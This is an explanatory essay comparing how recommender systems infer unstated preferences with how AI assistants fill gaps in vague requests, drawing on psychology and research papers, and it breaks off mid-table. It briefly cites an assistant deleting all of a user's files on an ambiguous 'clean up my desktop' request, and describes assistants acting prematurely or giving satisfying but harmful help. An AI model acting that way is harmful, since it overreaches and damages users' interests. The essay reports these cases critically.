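# Can AI systems infer what users want better than users can say it? The precedent of recommender systems

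## What would it mean for an AI to know what you want better than you can say it?

A recommender system is software that predicts how a person will respond to each item in a collection and shows them the items with the best predicted responses. The feeds of TikTok, YouTube and Netflix are examples. A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text or actions in response to a request. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that a company has set up to carry out users' requests, including long jobs that involve other software.

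Recommender systems and AI assistants both have to act without being told everything a person wants. Recommenders rely largely on records of what people watch, click and buy, and their success has led some observers to expect something similar from language models. The technology analyst Evans (2025), in *AI, networks and Mechanical Turks*, suggested that what Amazon and TikTok learned from their users' behaviour might come instead from a general-purpose language model that any company could plug in. Evans was writing about what to show people and sell them. A bolder version of the idea is that if software can work out what people will watch without asking them, an assistant could fill in whatever a vague request leaves out, and people could stop explaining what they want in detail.

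According to TikTok (2023), the app invites new users to pick categories of interest, such as pets or travel, and starts those who don't on a general selection of popular videos. A new viewer finishes some clips, swipes away from others, perhaps likes a few, and the feed narrows. After a week it might show mostly sourdough and mountain biking, though the viewer never typed either word. At every step the system has to infer how this person will respond to each of the videos it could show next.

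*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel adviser that a developer has built on a language model, with instructions to be friendly, avoid bookings and clarify ambiguous preferences. A user types "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July", and the model replies with a route from Beijing to Xi'an to Shanghai. The developer's instructions don't mention visas or July weather, so a reply may or may not cover them. The user's request gives even less detail. To do the job well, the assistant has to infer where the traveller is flying from, with whom, on what budget and with which passport, how they feel about crowds and summer heat, and whether they have already seen the Great Wall. Each of these details changes what a good trip would be, and the assistant has to put that trip together rather than choose from a ranked list of existing ones.

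### The basic terms

A person's intent is the result they are after in making a particular request, including conditions they did not mention. The traveller's intent might be a week of old cities and good food that two people can afford. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, put this idea into a simple mathematical form. Let M be all the possible outputs (here, all possible itineraries). A request carries a set E of explicit constraints and a set I of implicit ones, which the user expects the output to meet without having said so. Each constraint c is a test that an output y either passes, c(y) = 1, or fails, c(y) = 0. The acceptable outputs are

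{ y in M : c(y) = 1 for every c in E ∪ I }

For the China trip, E contains seven days, China and July. Everything else the traveller cares about is in I, and an itinerary that breaks one of those unstated conditions fails just as surely as one for August would.

A person's stated, revealed and considered preferences can differ. A stated preference is what they say they want, a revealed preference is what their choices and behaviour suggest they want, and a considered preference is what they would endorse wanting after reflection. Someone might tell friends they want to watch more documentaries, spend two hours on prank videos most nights, and decide on reflection that they want half an hour of pranks and an earlier bedtime. Behaviour only suggests what a person wants because, as Gabriel (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, many different sets of aims can explain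 the same conduct. A viewer who lets a cooking video run to the end may want to cook the dish, like the presenter's voice, or have fallen asleep.

Systems learn preferences from feedback. Explicit feedback is a signal a person gives deliberately to express a judgement, such as a like, a follow or a tap on TikTok's "Not Interested" button. Implicit feedback is a signal the system takes from behaviour that wasn't meant as a judgement, such as watch time or a quick swipe. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You* that other social media services start new users with explicit choices about whom to friend or follow, whereas TikTok starts with implicit signals, apart from an optional menu of categories.

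Requests can be ambiguous or underspecified, and the two problems are easy to confuse. An ambiguous request has wording that can be read in more than one way. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. An underspecified request omits something the right response depends on, so several responses fit it. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. If the only clue is that the animal can swim, the answer could be a penguin or a dolphin, even though the clue itself is clear. The China request has a little of both problems. It is ambiguous because "7-day" may or may not include the flights, and underspecified because it gives no budget.

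Researchers define underspecification differently. *LHAW* (2026), a test of AI agents on long tasks, uses the term only for requests that nobody could fulfil without the missing information. Yang and colleagues use it for any prompt that omits an essential requirement and leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours open. This wider definition is more useful for asking whether AI can infer what users want, because it includes gaps that a system might fill correctly without asking.

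### Four kinds of unstated want

People leave things out for different reasons, and the reason affects what a system would need to fill the gap. *Unknown knowns*, a panel abstract on gathering software requirements, lists customers who withhold knowledge for their own advantage, who do not realise it is worth mentioning, who try to express it and fail, or who do not realise they have it. For requests to an assistant, it is more useful to sort what users leave out into four kinds: wants that are too obvious to mention, wants they know but find hard to put into words, facts that only they have, and wants that have not yet formed.

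The traveller does not write that they need a bed each night in the city where the day ends. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues observe in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that leaving such things unsaid lets people communicate without spelling everything out, provided both sides share the same understanding of what was left out. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, calls such conditions "background desiderata". A programmer who asks for help with some code probably wants the answer in the same programming language, and might not think to mention it even if asked about their goals. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, give an example with higher stakes, the request "Delete old documents to free up space", which tacitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. To meet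 obvious wants, an assistant needs general knowledge of how people live and travel. It can then rely on a default guess, which is what a model assumes about an unstated detail when nothing in the request or context settles it, instead of bothering the user with a question.

Other wants are clear to the person but hard to describe. The traveller may see at a glance which of two streets they would rather spend an evening on, yet be unable to say what makes it better. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) write preference as the sum of a part that a program can check, a part that words can describe, a shared part that neither captures, and a remainder of noise and personal taste. For a research paper, their examples of the first three are reproducible experiments, comparison with appropriate baselines, and elegant presentation.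 The scheme applies only loosely to the traveller, because its inexpressible part is shared by a whole community of judges, while one person's taste goes into the remainder. Still, the practical problem is much the same. Asking the traveller for a better description will not help much, and the assistant would learn more from photographs of trips they loved or from having them choose between two hotels. The methods of recommender systems seem best suited to wants like these, because people can choose without having to describe what they want.

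The user may also leave out plain facts that would take only a few words to state, such as the passport, the budget, the friend with a bad knee, or the fortnight in Beijing two years ago. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) makes the general point that needs nobody has spoken or written down are unlikely to appear in the data that models learn from. An assistant could guess, perhaps correctly, that the traveller has never been to China, but it cannot confirm this from general knowledge. To find out, it has to ask the user a clarifying question before acting or consult personal context, meaning information about the individual such as past conversations, email or files.

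Huang and colleagues count what is missing with k, the smallest number of unknown values that would together determine the answer, whatever those values turn out to be. If the right plan depends only on the departure city and the passport, k is 2, and an assistant that asks only about the departure city still can't work out the plan. The passport also shows how the kinds can mix within one detail. A plan should obviously mention entry rules, but which rules apply depends on which passport the traveller holds.

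Wants that do not yet exist in any definite form are harder still. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, describe a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, dislikes the neutral draft, and can only suggest "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone, and the user is not sure. A very emotional draft feels like too much, and a toned-down one feels too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that they want something emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. In the paper's formal model, users can ask only for wants they have already discovered. A reply adds to those wants only when it raises or displays a possibility the user was disposed to accept. So a traveller who has no idea what pace they want can't answer a question about it, but may find out when shown a packed tour of three cities next to a slow week in one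 province.

But the two drafts may have created the traveller's preference instead of revealing it. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic describes research according to which people often construct their preferences while someone is eliciting them. Kim and colleagues instead model people as discovering a leaning they already have, but acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over what people end up wanting when they start with no direction. If construction is the better description, a different pair of drafts would have produced a different preference, and the traveller had no preferred pace for anyone to know before seeing them.

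People don't always have a hidden preference about what they leave unsaid, either. Wagner and colleagues treat two situations as separate cases: indifference, where any of several results will do, and delegation, where the person adopts the other party's judgement but won't accept just anything. The traveller may not care which airline they fly with, in which case a system that picks one shouldn't get credit for inferring a preference. They may leave the restaurants to the assistant and still be unhappy with seven dinners at the hotel.

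### Three claims of rising strength

The modest claim is that models often correctly infer requirements that users leave out. A researcher can test this by holding back a requirement and checking whether the output meets it anyway. The claim implies that users can sometimes skip stating a requirement, not that they would have stated it less accurately than the model inferred it.

It is a stronger claim to say that the model's guess is better than what the user would have written, and whether it holds depends heavily on which instructions the guess is compared with. The nine-word China request is a weak comparison, because the traveller wrote it quickly and left nearly everything out. A fairer comparison is what the same person would write with ten minutes and some effort, which is closer to what they *can* say. A model might plausibly improve on those instructions for conditions too obvious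 to come to mind and tastes the traveller struggles to describe. It is hard to see how it could do so for the budget, which the traveller need only write down. The claim can therefore be true of some details in a request and false of others.

The strongest claim is that users need not steer at all, where steering means specifying, correcting or approving what a system does, before or during the work. This does not follow from the claim about written instructions, because a guess that is better than ten minutes of writing may still be worse than the same guess plus one correction. Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose a trip depends on ten unstated details and an assistant gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). And some people want to choose part of the trip themselves, even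 if the assistant would have picked the same thing.

### Better by what measure?

Judging whether a guess improves on what the traveller wrote requires a separate standard, and there are three main candidates. One is the next choice, meaning which plan the person picks or whether they accept the one on offer. Another is later satisfaction, meaning how they rate the trip once they are home. The third is considered preference, meaning what they would endorse after thinking it over, including the costs.

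Suppose the assistant can offer five cities with every famous sight, or two cities with free afternoons, and it guesses that the traveller wants the slower trip. Whether that guess is right depends on when and how it is judged. In May the traveller looks at both plans and picks the five cities, so judged by their next choice, the guess was wrong. In July they come home worn out and wishing they had taken it easy, so judged by later satisfaction, it was right. By winter they may have changed their mind again and be glad they saw the terracotta army, since they will probably never go back.

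A person's next choice is easy to record but can be a poor measure of what they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that a person may click on a link without the click benefiting them or reflecting their values. Gabriel adds that people sometimes prefer what harms them, through ignorance or addiction for instance, and that people who have had little may learn to want little. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats preferences as proxies that are informative about a person's values but are not themselves the target. Later satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because a person's rating of a trip depends partly on the weather.

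Considered preference is the closest to what most people would mean by "what I really want", but the hardest to observe. Somebody has to work out what the traveller would endorse, which gives them some latitude to overrule what the traveller actually said. Anthropic's document asks Claude not to make too many assumptions about what a user "really" wants. The traveller is the obvious person to ask, but would then have to put the preference into words.

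## How well can people say what they want?

The hope that software could infer what people want better than they can say it rests partly on the assumption that people describe their wants badly. Psychologists have tested several relevant abilities, and people are much better at some than at others. Someone may be unable to explain why they picked a hotel but still know what kind of room they like, or know what they like but still write a poor request.

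### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence against self-knowledge. In one study, the two psychologists posed as consumer researchers in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it.

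Another experiment in the same paper tested whether people know more about their own choices than an outsider does. Women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers had varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had affected their ratings. For intelligence, their estimates matched the true effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). For how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she seemed and how flexible she seemed, the correlations were -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, no better than chance. A separate group never saw the file and guessed how such details would affect a person's ratings. They were as accurate as the women about intelligence and as inaccurate about the rest. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people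 who explain a choice mostly apply a general theory of what causes such choices, and do not observe their own minds at work.

If that is right, a system that knows how people generally choose could explain a user's choice about as well as the user can. But Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people can identify the causes of a decision, not whether they can observe themselves deciding. An assistant mainly needs users to know what they want, which is different from both. A traveller may know that they want a quiet room without knowing that they favour whichever hotel comes last on the page.

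More recent evidence suggests that people understand their own choices better than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 in a study of films. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

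They also recruited observers, showed each one all of a participant's choices, and paid them for accurate estimates of that person's weights. The observers still did worse than the participants themselves, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is a fairly direct test of whether a record of behaviour can replace asking, and in this case it couldn't. But the observers were human, and an algorithm with records of millions of other people might do as well as the participants.

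These findings warrant some caution. About half the participants in the home studies seem to have relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although accuracy stayed high when the researchers left those participants out (0.75 and 0.82). Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. The researchers also gave participants the list of nine attributes, which is much easier to work from than an empty text box. They asked for the weights after 100 choices, when participants may have worked out priorities they could not have stated at the start. Someone writing a request to an assistant usually has to state their priorities first.

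The older and newer results can both be true, because a person may know how much the kitchen mattered to them without noticing that they tend to pick the option on the right.

### Recognising and predicting what one likes

Some experiments suggest that people may not notice when they are given the option they rejected. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues asked 180 shoppers at a Swedish supermarket to compare two jams and two teas. After shoppers picked a favourite, the researchers offered them a second taste or sniff and asked why they liked it. For either the jam or the tea, the researchers had secretly flipped a double-ended jar, so the shopper was now sampling the one they had rejected. Shoppers objected immediately to only about 14% of these swaps. The share counted as detected rose to about a third when the researchers included shoppers who mentioned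 the swap later or said only that the flavour or smell had changed. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers detected no more than half of the swaps. Letting people keep the product they chose did not make them more likely to notice.

However, people can notice a swap without objecting to it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a similar experiment with photographs on a screen. Their 41 participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants looked through all the pairs and picked out those they thought had been switched. With these later reports included, they had caught 92%. Ten participants said nothing during the experiment but afterwards identified an average of nearly seven of their eight swaps. Nine of them explained that they had thought the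 wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swaps they didn't report, which is a sign of surprise.

This doesn't settle what happened with the jam, because Hall and colleagues also asked their shoppers afterwards, and the shoppers reported only a few more swaps. Flavours may be harder to remember than photographs. But the newer study gives reason not to treat a user's silence as approval. Someone who accepts an assistant's plan without comment may have noticed a mistake and assumed it was intentional, or blamed themselves.

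People also have trouble predicting what they will enjoy. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) describes an experiment in which 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photo and a profile he had written, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Seeing the other woman's rating cut the average error in half, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Even so, 75% of the women thought the photo and profile would have helped them predict better.

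This experiment is the most encouraging of these for the optimistic case, because recommender systems have plenty of data on other people's reactions to the same thing. But the experiment was tiny, and the women knew almost nothing about what they were predicting. People seem to do better with familiar activities. In *“Worse than I anticipated” or “This isn’t so bad”?*, students predicted how they would feel while studying, and their forecasts were not consistently too high or too low. The positive feelings they expected had a correlation of 0.72 with those they later reported. A traveller who has taken ten city breaks can probably predict fairly well how the eleventh will feel, but might predict a first trip to China in July better by asking someone who has been.

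### From a felt need to a request

Even someone who knows what they like may not be able to describe it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and said that we know more than we can tell. His standard example is a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but could not describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do it. Polanyi noted that the police had partly solved this problem by showing witnesses a large collection of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. A witness can recognise the right nose without being able to describe it, much as the traveller can point to the street where they would rather spend an evening.

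Librarians faced a related problem long before language models existed. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), the information scientist Robert Taylor described four stages in forming a library question. A person first has a visceral need, which may be only a vague dissatisfaction. This becomes a conscious need, which they can describe in a rambling way, and then a formalised need, which is a clear statement of what they want to know. Taylor called the final stage the compromised need. This is the question they actually put to the library, recast to suit what they think it can provide. For example, someone whose tomato plants keep dying might ask where the gardening books are, and a librarian who only points to the shelf may not help them with the plants.

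Taylor based his stages on interviews with librarians and information specialists, and he did not measure how much is lost between stages. Still, the stages show that a request reflects what the person believes about the system as well as what they want. People may leave out what they don't expect the system to use.

*ASK for Information Retrieval* (1982), by Nicholas Belkin and colleagues, describes an "anomalous state of knowledge" (ASK), in which a person recognises that something is missing from their understanding but cannot specify what would fill the gap. Search systems of the time looked for documents that matched the user's request, which assumed that users could describe the information they lacked. Belkin and colleagues thought it more sensible to ask users to describe the problem that had led them to search. For example, a gardener who can't name a plant disease can describe brown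 spots on the lower leaves.

This suggests a limit to the claim that people are bad at saying what they want. They may be bad at specifying a solution but quite good at describing their situation. A model that could turn that description into a solution would be valuable, but it would still depend on what the user had told it.

### When the want forms during the choice

Slovic's view is that people often construct their preferences while someone is asking about them. This is a more basic problem than the one facing Polanyi's witness, who has a particular face in mind, because people may have nothing definite in mind to begin with. The best-known evidence comes from *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), by Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic. They offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a modest win and the other with a low chance of a large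 one. Many people chose the safer bet when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the long shot when asked what each was worth. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when naming a price, and give more weight to the odds when choosing.

A system that learns about these people from their choices will infer the opposite preference from one that learns from the prices they name, and each will correctly predict the kind of behaviour it learned from. Neither result establishes which bet people *really* prefer, and there may be no answer. Choosing can also change later preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less, though it notes that others dispute the finding.

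A system can't infer a want that a person hasn't formed yet. It might still predict what the person will end up wanting, but that want depends partly on which options the system shows and in what order, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that the system inferred a want the person already had. This doesn't make the person's choice worthless, since people also work out what they want by looking at options with a friend or a travel agent.

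People construct only some of their preferences on the spot. Someone who has drunk their coffee black for 20 years already has a preference when a waiter asks about milk. People seem most likely to construct preferences when options are unfamiliar and trade-offs are awkward, which is also when they are most likely to want help.

### The Fantasia argument

*Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone et al., 2026) applies much of this psychology to AI assistants. The title refers to the 1940 Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep and wakes to a flood. In a "Fantasia interaction", an assistant commits to a concrete reading of a request that was only an early sign of what the user wanted. The researchers think this happens often because developers train assistants as if users arrive knowing their goals.

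They give three reasons why people write poor requests. The first is impatience, because people prefer quick action to slow planning and a chat box makes it very easy to send a half-formed thought. The second is that people misjudge what the assistant can do. Some overestimate it and expect it to fill in missing goals. Others underestimate it, like an applicant who asks for a draft personal statement without realising that the assistant could help them find a story worth telling. The third is that much of what people want is tacit.

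The paper also describes three ways in which taking such a request at face value can go wrong:

- **Premature execution:** the assistant does the work before the user has decided what they want, and the user then has to inspect and repair the result. The applicant asks for one draft after another and ends up doing most of the editing alone.
- **False satisfaction:** the answer feels helpful but works against the user's longer-term interests. Someone who is burnt out asks for productivity tips, gets good ones, and stays burnt out.
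- **Anchoring:** the first output shapes everything that follows. The applicant may revise a draft many times without ever considering a different story.

As a remedy, Jo and colleagues want assistants to help people form their goals, for instance by suggesting other kinds of help, asking questions or showing options side by side. They doubt that remembering a user's habits will be enough. An assistant can learn that somebody codes in Python and likes bullet points, but that person's needs may change from one task to the next.

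This position paper draws on earlier studies and illustrative conversations rather than an experiment. Some of the conversations were with models that other teams had trained to work with users over several turns. The paper doesn't measure how often the three failures occur or show that its remedy prevents them. It does suggest measurements that could test the argument, such as how much users have to revise and how closely a final text resembles the assistant's first attempt.

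Jo and colleagues accept that people often discover what they want only when they see possibilities, which is a reason for an assistant to produce a draft early. But they also worry that a draft could anchor the user, which is a reason to wait. Showing several different drafts might help, although the assistant would still choose the range of options.

The paper agrees with the optimists that people often express their wants badly, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If a request is an early and unreliable sign of a want that is still forming, a confident guess may do more harm than a slower exchange. Whether that holds for a given request depends on why it was vague. The paper gives three reasons for poor requests, and only one is that users can't put their wants into words. In the other two cases, users could say more but are impatient or don't realise that it would help.

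### Could people say more if they tried?

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), Petridis, Liu and colleagues asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long piece of work twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI system. The versions for colleagues gave the broad aim and left room to explore, while those for AI were exhaustive, with step-by-step instructions, background material and rules about when to check in. One participant reused everything they had written for a colleague and added further instructions for the AI, including a daily report with five required points and a request not to be too verbose.

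The same participants wrote more for the AI because they didn't trust it to infer their intentions or set priorities, and less for the colleague because they expected a person to work out what they left unsaid and didn't want to waste that person's time. How much people write therefore depends a good deal on who they think will read it, so a short request is poor evidence that the user couldn't have written a longer one.

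Keeping a request short is also often sensible. If an assistant replies in ten seconds and the user can correct it in one sentence, ten minutes of careful writing would be a waste. Careful writing makes more sense when the assistant will work alone for hours.

The study is limited because its participants were early adopters of AI. Nobody carried out the instructions either, so it doesn't show that the long versions were complete or even correct. Participants wanted an AI that would examine their goals and point out ambiguities, which suggests they didn't believe they had thought of everything. People can say much more about what they want than they usually do, but probably not everything that matters.

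Users also know things that only they can say. Although Nisbett and Wilson had doubts about introspection, they wrote that people have "direct access to a great storehouse of private knowledge". This included facts about their own past, what they are paying attention to and their current sensations. Nisbett and Wilson thought people also know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. The traveller, for example, knows about the money in the holiday fund, the friend's bad knee and a promise to be home by the 20th. An assistant with access to email might find some of these facts, but only if somebody had written them down.

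### Which unstated wants does this cover?

The case that people state their wants poorly is strongest for wants they know but find hard to put into words. A system that learns from choices may be able to infer these wants better than people can state them. People probably also cannot state wants they have not yet formed, but then there is no existing want for a system to infer.

None of these experiments tests wants that are too obvious to mention. The traveller could easily write that they need a bed every night, but they leave it out for the same reason that the professionals kept their instructions to colleagues short. A model that fills this gap correctly saves them some typing, but it doesn't know their wants any better than they do. The evidence favours the user on facts that only the user has. People who cannot explain why they preferred one pair of stockings to another can still say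 how much they are willing to spend.

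## How do recommender systems infer preferences nobody stated?

When someone opens an app, its recommender system picks some plausible items, uses records of past behaviour to predict how the person will respond to each, ranks them and shows the top of the list. It then records the person's reaction and uses it in the next round of predictions.

Companies have published a good deal about how their recommender systems infer preferences. TikTok first explained its feed in June 2020, according to Tech Brew's *TikTok Provides Details on Recommendation System* (2020). Engineers at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok and its sister app Douyin, have since described some of their systems in detail.

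### Turning behaviour into data

TikTok says it uses signals that include which videos a person has watched, finished, liked or skipped, which accounts they follow, and their region, language and device. Most of the useful information comes from behaviour, because there is so much of it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years. If the average video lasts 20 seconds and the person skips half of them, TikTok would record their response to more than half a million videos.

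Records of what people watch or buy are hard to interpret. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a television recommender that had only viewing records to learn from. These contained no clear dislikes, since a person who never watched a show may have disliked it, never heard of it or been busy when it was on. Such records are also noisy, because people do things for reasons unrelated to their tastes, such as buying a book as a gift. More frequent viewing did not mean a stronger preference, since someone might watch a fairly good series every week and their favourite film only once. But repeated viewing is better evidence that a person likes something at all, because a single viewing could be an accident.

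TikTok's design largely makes up for the lack of explicit dislikes. Eugene Wei (2020), in *Seeing Like an Algorithm*, points out that the app fills the screen with one video and starts playing it immediately, so whatever the viewer does next is a response to that video. A quick swipe suggests a lack of interest, while a replay, a share or a tap on the soundtrack suggests interest. Because the videos are so short, ten minutes of viewing can produce dozens of these responses. Facebook and similar feeds show several posts at once. A user may read one with pleasure or irritation and press nothing, and the company can't tell which post they read or how they felt about it.

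Wei's argument explains how TikTok gets a response to nearly everything it shows, but not what each response means. A viewer may swipe away quickly because they have reached their bus stop rather than because they dislike the video.

### Learning one person's taste from other people

The system also has to predict responses to videos the person has never seen. A common method is collaborative filtering, which uses the behaviour of many people to predict the behaviour of one. TikTok gives the example of two users who have both engaged with the same two videos. If one of them has also engaged with a third, the system may predict that the other will too, even if nobody knows what the three videos have in common.

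Amazon used a simple form of collaborative filtering in the late 1990s to recommend products that other customers had bought together. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings and offered a million dollars for the most accurate method of predicting them. The competition drew attention to matrix factorization. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes this technique as superior to older methods that looked for similar users or items directly.

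Matrix factorization starts with a table of recorded behaviour that has a row for each person and a column for each item. The software gives every person and every item a short list of numbers, known as a vector. To predict how much a person will like an item, it multiplies the matching numbers in their two vectors and adds up the results. It adjusts the vectors until its predictions come close to the recorded behaviour, and can then use the vectors to predict responses missing from the table.

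Hu and colleagues adapted the technique to implicit feedback. Let r_ui be the number of times user u has watched show i, so that 0.7 means 70% of the show and 2 means two full viewings. They derive two quantities from this number:

- **Preference:** p_ui is 1 if the user has watched any of the show, and 0 otherwise.
- **Confidence:** c_ui = 1 + α × r_ui, where α is a constant. A value of 40 worked well in their experiments.

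The software then looks for the user vectors x_u and item vectors y_i that make the following total as small as possible:

Σ c_ui (p_ui − x_u · y_i)² + λ (Σ |x_u|² + Σ |y_i|²)

The first sum covers every pair of user and show. The brackets contain the difference between the recorded preference and the predicted one. The software squares this error and multiplies it by the confidence, so a mistake about a show that someone has watched once in full counts 41 times as much as a mistake about one they haven't watched. The part after λ penalises large numbers, which helps stop the model fitting chance patterns in the data. To find the best vectors, the software holds the item vectors fixed while it calculates the user vectors, then does the reverse, typically for about ten rounds.

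The table shows how this works with an invented example of four people and four videos. A 1 means that the person watched the video once to the end.

| | Sourdough | Bagels | Trail ride | Bike repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each vector has two numbers. Ana and Ben watched both baking videos and Chloe watched both cycling videos, so the software can fit the table well by placing the baking videos near (1, 0) and the cycling videos near (0, 1). It now needs a vector (a, b) for Dev, who has watched only the sourdough video. If we leave out the λ term for simplicity, the total error for Dev is

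41(1 − a)² + a² + 2b²

This is smallest when a is 41/42, or about 0.98, and b is 0. Dev's predicted preference is therefore 0.98 for the bagel video and 0 for the trail ride. If the software gave all four videos equal confidence, a would be only 0.5, because not having watched the bagel video would count as much as having watched the sourdough one.

Dev never asked for bagels, and nothing in the calculation identifies either video as about baking. "Baking" is a human label for a pattern in who watched what. The software found the pattern only because Ana and Ben had watched both videos, so it could not have done the same for a new video that nobody had watched. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and they usually address it with information about the item itself, such as its title or soundtrack.

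### What large platforms use now

Netflix had only about 18,000 titles at the time of its competition. Narayanan considers this form of matrix factorization impractical for social media, where there are billions of posts and new ones arrive constantly. Many platforms still represent people and items as lists of numbers, but they usually calculate those numbers with neural networks.

Recommenders can now take much more of a person's history into account. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model on Douyin that compares each candidate video with up to 10,000 of the viewer's past interactions. The model weights each interaction by its relevance to the candidate, so for a bagel recipe, a sourdough video from last month may matter more than the football the viewer watched last night. It then combines the weighted history with other information about the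 viewer and the video to estimate the probability that the viewer will watch to the end. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its estimates for past viewings come closer to what the viewers did.

A person can build up roughly 100,000 interactions in a year on Douyin. *SequenceO1* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that compresses up to that many into about a thousand vectors, while still comparing each candidate video directly with the latest 10,000 interactions. In a one-month live test on Douyin, it increased finished views by 2.3% and viewing time by 1.5%, and reduced dislikes by 7.0%, compared with the previous model, which already used long histories but summarised them more crudely.

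Some companies have also started building recommenders from language models. In *PLUM* (2025), He, Heldt and colleagues took a version of Google's Gemini and trained it further on YouTube viewing histories and information about videos. They give each video a short code called a semantic ID, and videos that have similar content or that people often watch together get similar codes. The model takes the codes of about 100 videos a person recently watched and generates the code of one they might watch next, much as a language model generates the next word of a sentence. YouTube uses the model to find candidate videos to recommend. According to *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use such codes in ranking, where they help rank new items.

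He and colleagues tested how much the model benefited from its original training on text. They measured how often the video that a person went on to watch was among the model's top ten predictions:

| Starting point | Without further YouTube training | With further YouTube training |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 19% | 27% |
| Language model | 23% | 28% |

Starting from a language model added four percentage points without the further training on YouTube data, but only one with it. All four versions also learned from viewing records in a final stage, so the experiment doesn't show how a language model would perform without those records. He and colleagues note that language models with no such training have performed worse than conventional recommenders even on small public datasets. They think the main difficulty is that these models have not learned from the behaviour of a service's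 users or from its collection of items.

Engineers at Netflix had similar problems. In *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026), they report that language models without special training recommended too many popular titles and made up titles that weren't in the Netflix catalogue. Their own system writes out a member's history as text for a language model. It includes details of long viewings and thumbs-up ratings, leaves out very short viewings and condenses binges. The model then scores only titles in the catalogue, so it can't recommend anything else. In a large live test, the system did better than Netflix's existing ranker on the main measures.

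### From predictions to a feed

Running a large model on every video for every visit would take far too long, so a faster system first narrows the collection to a few hundred candidates. The large model then runs only on those. For each candidate, TikTok predicts how likely the viewer is to like, share, finish or skip it, among other responses, and combines these predictions into a single score.

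A leaked document for TikTok employees gives a simplified version of the calculation. Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described the document for the New York Times in 2021. According to Gizmodo, its title was "TikTok Algo 101", a TikTok spokesperson confirmed that it was authentic, and it contained this formula:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

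Each P is the predicted probability of an action, E(playtime) is the expected viewing time, and each V is the weight given to that response. According to the document, the real equation is much more complicated but follows the same logic.

The formula can be tried out with invented weights of 1 for a like, 2 for a comment, 0.1 for each second of viewing and 0.5 for a play:

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected playtime | P(play) | Score |
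|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 8 seconds | 0.9 | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.37 |
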